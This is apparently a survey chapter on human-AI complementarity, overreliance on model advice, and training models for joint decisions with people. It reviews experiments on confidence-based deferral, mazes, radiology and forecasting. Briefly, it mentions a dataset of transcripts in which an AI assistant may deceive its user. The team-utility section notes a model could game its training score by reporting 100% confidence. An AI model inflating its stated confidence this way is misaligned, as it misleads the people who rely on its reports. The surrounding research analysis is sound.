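Suppose that a person and a model are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong in 9% of cases, so someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would score 91%. With a correlation of 0.5 the maximum drops to 80.5%, and with 0.9 it drops to 72.1%, only about two percentage points better than either alone.

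The second condition determines how much of that room for improvement the pair can use. In the previous section's example, the model was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. Always following the model would therefore settle 75% of them correctly, and the pair has to do better than that to achieve complementarity. The pair would need to settle more than 50% correctly if the person and the model were equally accurate, and the required share rises as the gap in their accuracy widens.

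Calibration alone does not meet this second condition. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help people decide which answers to reject. For that, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, combine the two conditions by deriving a limit on the error correlation. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who separated reliance loss from discrimination loss.) Above the limit, no rule that uses only the two answers and their stated confidence can beat the better member, because highly correlated members disagree mainly when both are unsure, and their confidence then can't show which answer is right. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance on a yes-or-no question, the limit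 is about equal to their accuracy. Two members who are each right 55% of the time could gain only if the correlation were below about 0.55. The limit depends on a mathematical model of how confidence arises, and the simple formula becomes unreliable for more accurate members. The limit also does not apply to a conversation in which the person and the model reach an answer that neither had at first.

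Different errors matter even more when people don't know how good the model is, as often happens with a new model or a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analysed a forecaster who wants to use a model's forecast with a guarantee of doing better than alone. This is a question about augmentation, because they compare the result with the person's own forecast. If the forecaster knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. A forecaster who knows only the least the model can do needs a stricter condition:

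γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest covariance (a measure of how much two quantities move together) that the person's and the model's errors might have. δ is the smallest covariance that the model's forecasts might have with the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.2, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.1. If the person's forecasts are noisier and *v* is 0.6, the limit rises to 0.3. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee therefore requires either a person who forecasts poorly or a model that forecasts well, which Byun and Wilder see as a step towards automation. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition always holds.

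Current models often make errors similar to people's, which limits how much the two can gain by working together. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from OpenAI. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They then prompted the models to correct likely human errors, argue against the obvious view or use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, and in that case the combined forecast was only slightly better than the best use of the human forecast alone. Developers may have to train models specifically for joint decisions with people.

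### Choosing between answers by confidence

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence can be used to choose between a person's answer and a model's. The researchers gathered 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, long documents, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. Three to five people without special expertise, who could search the web, also answered each item and rated their confidence.

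The researchers excluded 300 factual questions that the model almost always got right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set rules for choosing between the people's answer and the model's, and tested the rules on the other 952. One of the two best rules took the people's answer only if their confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another. It scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone and 49.9% for the people's majority answer. The gain over the model alone is about four items, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

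People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. The tested rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain over the model alone. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception transcripts its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore took the model's answer on at least 93% of items.

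The large gap in ability made the task especially hard. A follow-up by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, removed most of that gap. They selected 3,957 items on which both people and models make mistakes and compared the majority answer of three people with answers from Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how the errors overlapped in each study:

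| Share of items | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41% | 50% |
| Only the model right | 28% | 16% |
| Only the people right | 9% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 22% | 22% |
| Share of disagreements to settle correctly to beat the model | more than 76% | more than 55% |

In the follow-up, people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, while a perfect rule would have reached 78.0%. The first condition therefore held well enough to allow a large gain. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so a person added more new information than a second model would have.

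Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever did better. This figure overstates the rules' performance, because the researchers picked each best rule by its score on the test items. Better calibration did not reliably help to identify errors.

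Confidence may be the wrong signal for some of these choices. In one set of factual questions, Xu and colleagues found 12 that only the people answered correctly, and all 12 needed just a single search, such as finding an actor's oldest film as a producer. The model did better on questions that required linking several facts. A rule based on the type of question might use that difference, but the pattern was found in only 12 questions and needs to be tested on new ones.

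### Helping people can make their answers less useful

Giving people the model's suggestions before they answer can raise their individual accuracy with much less effect on the combined answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on the items where the model was least confident, showing participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority answer rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

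Most of the improvement came from items the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. If people gain mainly by adopting the model's right answers, combining their answers with the model's adds little, because the model already had those answers. A perfect choice between the model's answer and the people's majority answer would have scored 53.3% without the suggestions and 51.6% with them. When individual answers were used instead of the majority answer, that score rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, so the suggestions did not always reduce what people could add.

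Shi and colleagues found a clearer loss. They showed three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, to make people less likely to defer to its first choice. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on items that the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the suggestions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.

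Dividing the task had mixed results in another condition of Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the model split each item into about nine smaller questions and passed the ones it was least sure of to people. This seemed to help with searching for facts and reading long texts. It failed on the deception transcripts because the model produced questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Each type of task had at most 46 test items, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. Still, the failure suggests that dividing work may not always bring the benefit found in the 2026 meta-analysis, because the answers to the smaller questions must together answer the original one.

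### A case where people added value

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found complementarity in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. In three computer games, participants decided how much stock to order each period. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. In one game, some orders never arrived.

Each participant was to play all three games, with a different kind of help in each. In one, a standard ordering algorithm recommended a quantity. In another, the participant also saw a recommendation and written reasons from a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the algorithm's output. In the third, the model placed the orders and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. A score of 1 means meeting all demand without storing leftover stock.

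| Who ordered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Model, with the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, with the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model, with guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, with both recommendations | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues took the better score in each game, whether the person's or the model's, and these scores averaged 0.484. People with both recommendations scored 0.534, about 10% more. The baseline for people already included the algorithm's advice, so the experiment shows what a language model adds to an older tool, not how people perform without any help.

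An average like this can arise even if no individual beats both baselines. Suppose half the participants score 0.4 alone, the other half score 0.6, and the model scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 0.55, above both the model's score and the participants' average alone. But each participant has only matched the higher of their own solo score and the model's.

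Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many individuals gained. They could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the model, so they compared groups. For example, 80% of people might score no more than a certain amount if they took the better of their own result and the model's. If only 20% score that little when they work with the model, at least 60% must have gained. The estimated minimums for the three games were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. With only about 20 people per group, random differences tend to inflate these estimates. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one game.

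The records of play suggest that people helped by changing their orders after sudden jumps in demand, ordering fewer blazers in summer, and ordering more when deliveries went missing. The algorithm still counted the missing deliveries as on their way, and the model sometimes failed to detect the problem.

Several features of the game may explain why the result differs from those of Xu and Shi. People and the model were close in ability, but this was also true in Shi and colleagues' study, so it is evidently not enough. The players could see evidence that a recommendation was wrong, such as stock that never arrived, and they learned the outcome of each order before placing later ones. People answering isolated questions had no such feedback. Players could also adjust a quantity by any amount instead of choosing between two answers. Taking part in every decision seems to have mattered too,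 since people who only gave occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so its results don't establish which were necessary. A stronger model might detect missing deliveries on its own, which would leave people less to add.

### Whether complementarity is the right target

Where a model is much better than its users, aiming for complementarity may be a mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning in which the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. It argues that when a model is already stronger on decisions with checkable answers, adding a person often makes the result worse unless someone has designed the collaboration carefully. In such cases, an organisation should let the model decide if accuracy is all that matters.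 The possible benefit of adding a person also shrinks as models improve, since a model that is right 98% of the time leaves at most two percentage points to gain.

The main reply is that using the model alone may not be an option. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. In medicine and the courts, a person usually remains accountable for the decision. A hospital that requires a physician to approve every diagnosis can't use the model alone to get its 92%. It needs to know which tool or way of working leads that physician to the best decisions.

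This reply gives a reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not show that the person makes the decision more accurate. The right measure depends on why the person is there. If the person is there to catch the model's errors, the share of errors corrected matters more than overall accuracy, and the suggestions in Shi and colleagues' study were associated with a sharp fall in that share. If the person is there to explain the decision to a patient and answer for it, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. In either case, a comparison with the model working alone shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping a person in charge.

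In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise broader objections. They argue that complementarity lacks a clear theoretical basis and can only be established afterwards, when the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the model for a current patient. It is also relative. If a person is right 20% of the time, a model 25% and the pair 27%, the pair achieves complementarity but is still wrong 73% of the time. An overall gain can hide worse results for one group of patients, and the usual definition ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve it. Shi and colleagues found, for example, that people sometimes took much longer with assistance without becoming more accurate.

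Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity but give it a smaller role. They treat a record of it as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working with a model is reliable, and would weigh it with evidence on fairness, accountability and the time required. They also recommend reporting gains in relation to their costs. Such a record describes a particular model and group of users, so an organisation would need to repeat the test when the developer replaces the model or the users' work changes.

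## Why people accept wrong answers

People accept some wrong answers because nothing distinguishes them from right ones, but they also accept wrong answers they could have caught. They may find checking too much work, stop asking whether they know enough to answer, expect a model to succeed where it fails, or give its advice the wrong weight relative to their own evidence. These causes require different changes to a model.

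### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between solving a task alone, checking the model's answer, and simply accepting it. They weigh these options, mostly without noticing, and pick whichever seems to offer the best return for the effort. If so, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

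A simplified rule captures the idea. Checking pays when:

chance that the model is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × value of a right answer > cost of checking

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, checking always reveals the right answer, and a person earns 50 cents for each right answer. Checking then earns them an extra 10 cents per question on average, so it makes sense if they would do the work for less than that. If a right answer earns only one cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent, and most people would not bother.

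Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

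The first experiment varied maze size. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on small or medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on medium mazes too. Their explanation is that a highlighted path saves little work when a maze is easy to solve unaided and a lot when it is hard.

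When participants got the same path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right") instead of seeing it highlighted, they overrelied more, about as much as with no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

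In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to see the path as well as the suggestion. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that people weigh costs against benefits. But the highlighted path had not clearly reduced overreliance on medium mazes, so people may value an explanation without using it to catch errors.

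A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because the path proves whether the exit is right. An explanation of a medical diagnosis rarely proves whether the diagnosis is right. The account may still explain why explanations have failed in other experiments. If reading the model's argument takes as much work as answering the question, the explanation does not make checking easier.

Time pressure should encourage overreliance, since it leaves people less time to check answers. Shaw and Nave studied its effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a set of three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give right answers on some problems and wrong ones on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without the chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was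 right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Time pressure changed overall accuracy in the second experiment, as did payment and feedback in the third, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy in both. Rewards can therefore reduce overreliance, as they did in the mazes, without removing it.

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, that people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. Consulting it was optional, and people who chose to may have been less sure of their own answers than those who didn't.

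Some of the variation between people seems to come from *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. Shaw and Nave found that people with a lower need for cognition followed the chatbot more, as did people who trusted AI more. The maze experiments give weaker support. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait to change how much explanations helped on the largest mazes, but found no clear evidence that it did. An unplanned analysis of the medium mazes suggested that explanations made less difference to people with a high need for cognition.

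Developers can make a model's errors easier to find, though they can't change users' personalities or deadlines. When answers are equally likely to be right, training could favour the one that a person can check fastest, such as a calculation that shows its intermediate results. Researchers could then plant errors and measure how quickly people find them. The last maze experiment suggests that how much people like an explanation is a poor substitute for this measure.

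### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People have to notice that they are unsure before they can decide whether to check an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

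The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because online text rarely mentions them and a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but don't estimate how often AI systems give it.

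The table gives the results for participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy:

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined to answer, without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from the live model | 36% and 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | On request, from recorded wrong answers | 44% and 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | On request, from recorded answers | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
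| 3 | On request, from recorded answers | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| 4 | Automatically, from recorded answers | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |

Across the last three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. But in experiment 2, which asked people how sure they were on a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

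Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering pays only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given how sure they felt, but they were too confident.

The payments did make people more careful. When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, they asked less often. In experiment 3, for example, they asked 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. In experiment 4, accuracy with AI rose from 7% to 14%. But people with AI still declined at most 8% of the time, while those without it declined up to 41% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of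 the three experiments.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants presumably did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, so some of this reliance may have been a reasonable strategy, even though it led to wrong answers. The cases where participants gave up correct answers are stronger evidence of a problem, because those participants had better information than the model.

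If the model had declined to answer, participants would have had no wrong answer to adopt. Developers can encourage a model to decline by scoring its answers in training the same way the experimenters paid participants, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. The model then scores best by declining whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. Such a model would give fewer wrong answers, but the experiments did not test whether seeing it decline would also make people more willing to admit that they don't know.

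### Misjudging where a model will succeed

People also decide which questions to give a model, usually after seeing it answer only a few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these decisions the *human generalization function*, which takes a question and the model's response and gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

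A stronger model can be less reliable in use if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic questions and the second model questions in all three subjects. With ten questions in each subject, the first model gets 10 out of 10 right and the second gets 20 out of 30. The second model answers more questions correctly, but it also makes ten errors that the user did not expect. Which model is better to use depends on how much harm an error does.

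To learn how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to have an effect. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change in 46% of pairs after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

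They used these predictions to compare eight models, with the score:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *b* is the probability the person assigns to the model answering correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. α sets how much it matters to expect failure when the model will fail. Each value of α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1, which suits minor errors, and 99% when α is 99, which suits very serious ones. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

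GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. GPT-4's successes had led people to expect too much of it. However, the differences at the 99% threshold are small, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions rather than reports from people who had used these models. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

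People's reasoning about models may change more slowly than the models do. In laboratory experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. They treat a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. This can lead to underreliance as well as overreliance, because a model that fails at something simple may still be good at most other things. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

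Current models still violate these expectations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same problem. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they answered every version in a group correctly on all four tries for only 85.8% of groups. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The five models also made fewer errors than people working without tools, who answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

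Models' errors are hard to anticipate because they tend to fall on different kinds of questions from people's errors. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on those about images (84%) and least accurate on maths and step-by-step procedures (76%). Models were less accurate on images (83%) than on maths and procedures (98%). The figures for people and models come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. It suggests that people who rely on their own sense of what is difficult will often choose the wrong answers to check.

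A model's success on one question is a poor guide to whether it will answer a similar one correctly. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake within a group of four versions of a question, it had usually failed on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Asking the same question again may not help either. In four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the best results, was wrong all four times on about 2% of questions and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 0.4%, so a user who repeated a question after a wrong answer would usually get the same error again.

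*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a very good model can be difficult to use if people can't infer where it is reliable. Developers could therefore train models to give consistent answers across versions of a problem, and test them on the tasks people would give them after seeing them succeed a few times. By the standard Vafa and colleagues propose, the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably. Before release, a developer could measure this by asking users to predict the model's results.

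### Experts and the weight of advice

The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but experts can also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and information about the patient's background. The background information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

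Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors by radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each alone raise the odds to 4 to 1. If they are based on separate evidence, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. If both are based on the same shadow in the same image, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be too sure whenever the AI agrees.

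*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports this underweighting both in the radiologists' data and in a separate experiment on AI recommendations, so it is not specific to radiologists. People also tend to discount human advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when averaging the two would be more accurate.

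The same habit can produce both this result and the mammography results, which seem to contradict it because even very experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions. Someone who moves their estimate 40% of the way towards every prediction gains too little from the good ones and is still misled by the bad ones. The form of the advice may also matter, since the mammography readers saw a definite grade and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities.

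Experts' reliance also changes with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing an AI tool to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them. These figures measure agreement, so the fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned that the tool was good, that they had stopped looking as carefully, or both. The researchers found no change in patient mortality, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a coarse measure of missed or false diagnoses.

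One response is to stop asking experts to combine their own evidence with a model's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists' errors in weighing predictions can be corrected, the best arrangement gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed a similar separation of roles, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. The model then needs to identify the cases it should pass to a person, which is called deferral. Where an expert has to see every case, the model could instead focus on evidence the expert lacks, so that its advice repeats less of what they already know.

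### Whether better models remove the problem

Overreliance might fade as models make fewer mistakes, and recent progress gives this idea some support. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions. All three failed the hardest one, about which vehicle a character drives, but they were often right on the others. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of question groups correctly every time, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 73.7% correctly every time. A warning or training exercise based on one model's typical errors may soon be out of date.

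Better models can also reduce the harm from wrong answers even if people check less. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its users accept 50 of those errors. A better model makes 10 errors, but its users have grown used to right answers and accept 9. The rate of overreliance has risen from 50% to 90%, but the number of accepted errors has fallen from 50 to 9. Users are worse off only if the harm per remaining error, or the number of answers they ask for, grows to more than about 5.5 times what it was.

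The cost-benefit account predicts that people will check less as errors become rarer. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents and the model is wrong 1% of the time, checking gains only half a cent on average. People may also give a better model more important work, where errors do more harm. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a better model's errors may be harder to catch.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated users who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it, and who learned from the results. On hard tasks, replacing a poor AI with a good one raised accuracy from 52% to 84% and cut the overreliance score from 0.280 to 0.119. But users of the good AI fell further short of the best choices open to them, with an average loss of 0.441, compared with 0.167 for users of the poor AI. When their own judgment would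 have been better, users of the good AI relied on it only 4.5% of the time.

The simulation assumes that people who accept answers without checking come to think too highly of the AI, so it can't show that real users would behave this way. It does suggest that a better model can improve results while leaving a larger share of the possible benefit unused. Biswas also found that overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when simulated users were influenced by seeing others accept answers unchecked, an effect that experiments on isolated individuals would miss.

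Most experiments in this section used advice that was wrong far more often than a current model's. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the advice were usually right. To test the objection directly, researchers could give people an older and a newer model for the same work, let them choose which tasks to hand over, and compare the total harm from the errors they accept with each model.

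## Training a model for the joint decision

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself, even when a person will make the final decision. Standard training counts every error, whether the person would ignore the model's answer, in which case the error does no harm, or accept it without checking. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to improve the result that the person and the model achieve together. To calculate that result, they need a description of how the person will respond. If the description is wrong, the new model may help real users less than one trained in the standard way.

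### Team utility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who sees a model's answer and its confidence, and then either accepts the answer or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 and an error costs β. Solving the task alone costs an extra λ in time and effort, and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If the model's confidence *p* equals its chance of being right, the two options are worth:

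accepting = p − (1 − p)β

solving alone = a − (1 − a)β − λ

The person should accept when accepting is worth at least as much as solving alone. Rearranging the two expressions gives a threshold:

accept when p ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

The threshold rises if errors cost more or the person is more accurate, and falls if solving the task takes more effort.

Suppose that β = 1, λ = 0.5 and *a* = 1, so the person is always right but has to work for it. The threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Solving a case alone is worth 0.5, and accepting an answer is worth 2p − 1. Two calibrated models each answer 100 cases:

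| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the person accepts | 60 at 90% confidence | 70 at 95% confidence |
| Cases the person solves alone | 40 at 70% confidence | 30 at 50% confidence |
| Model's accuracy by itself | 82% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions by the pair | 94 | 96.5 |
| Team utility per case | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Model A's team utility is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.68, and Model B's is (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.78. Model B is slightly less accurate overall, but most of its errors fall in cases that the person solves alone. The person does less work with Model B and makes fewer mistakes.

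Bansal and colleagues turned team utility into a training objective and compared it with standard training on four real data sets, two about credit, one about repeat offending and one about deaths in hospital. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each, with the same values of β, λ and *a* as in the example. Training from scratch failed because an untrained model has low confidence on almost every case. The person then solves every case, so small changes to the model don't affect the result and provide no signal for improving it. The researchers therefore started from the most accurate model and adjusted it.

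The researchers scored the results in two ways. *Expected utility* scores each accepted answer according to the probability the model assigned to the correct label. *Empirical utility* counts each accepted answer as right or wrong. The new objective raised expected utility in six of the eight comparisons with standard training, but lowered empirical utility in all eight. Both measures rose on a synthetic data set they had created to illustrate the idea.

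The six gains are also less useful than they seem. Four of them, on one of the credit data sets and on repeat offending, only raised expected utility to 0.5, which is what the person would get by solving every case alone. On that credit data set, the new linear model had low confidence in every prediction after training, so the person would never accept its advice. The standard linear model's empirical utility there was 0.575, so the person would have been better off keeping it. Only the hospital data showed a gain from a model that people would still use. The linear model's expected utility there rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but its empirical utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

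The formula for expected utility explains part of this mismatch. Suppose a model gives some answers with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. With β = 1, each right answer scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one scores 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, for an average of 0.36. The person's real average payoff from accepting these answers is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because 0.36 is below the 0.5 for solving alone, training on this formula can make the model withdraw advice that the person would benefit from accepting. The model could also raise its average score from 0.36 to 0.6 by reporting 100% confidence in these answers, which would mislead anyone who relied on its stated confidence.

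Bansal and colleagues checked whether the mismatch arose only because training had found a poor solution. They reduced each real data set to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, and the mismatch remained. They also varied the assumed user, and gains in expected utility were larger when that person was less accurate. For the linear model on the same credit data, the gain was 0.133 for a person who was right 80% of the time and 0.013 for one who was always right. On most data sets the gains shrank as the penalty for errors increased, because a higher penalty raises the threshold and the person accepts fewer answers. All of these results are calculated for an assumed user. Bansal and colleagues did not test the models with people, and they call such tests an important next step.

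### How real users differ from the assumed one

The calculation assumes rational users who believe the model's stated confidence, know their own accuracy and always choose the option with the higher expected value. The experiments on effort and payment in the previous section suggest that people weigh benefits and drawbacks in roughly this way, but that section also includes examples of people who were too sure of wrong answers and experts who gave predictions too little weight.

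*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) gives some evidence on how well real users choose. The AI was a classifier that gave every participant the same answers and confidence. In 1,395 cases, the user's provisional answer differed from the AI's. In these cases, relative self-reliance (how often users kept their own answer when it was right) and relative AI reliance (how often they switched to the AI's answer when it was right) added up to 1.47. Switching at random would give a sum of about 1, and perfect judgment would give 2. On items that the AI got right, people with the AI scored between 6.3 and 24.7 percentage points higher than people alone, depending on the task. On all 23 items that the AI got wrong, they scored lower than people alone. A rational user would also accept some confident errors, so these losses do not by themselves refute the assumption that users are rational. A direct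 test would be to show people the same answers with different stated confidence and check whether they start accepting them near the calculated threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the person is equally accurate in every case, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose the person in the example is right only 60% of the time in the cases where either model is unsure. Solving one of those cases is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the person should accept the model's answer even there. The average value per case is now (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 0.64 with Model A and (70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.63 with Model B, so the more accurate model is slightly better again. A developer therefore has to measure people's accuracy on different kinds of cases before deciding where the model can be less accurate.

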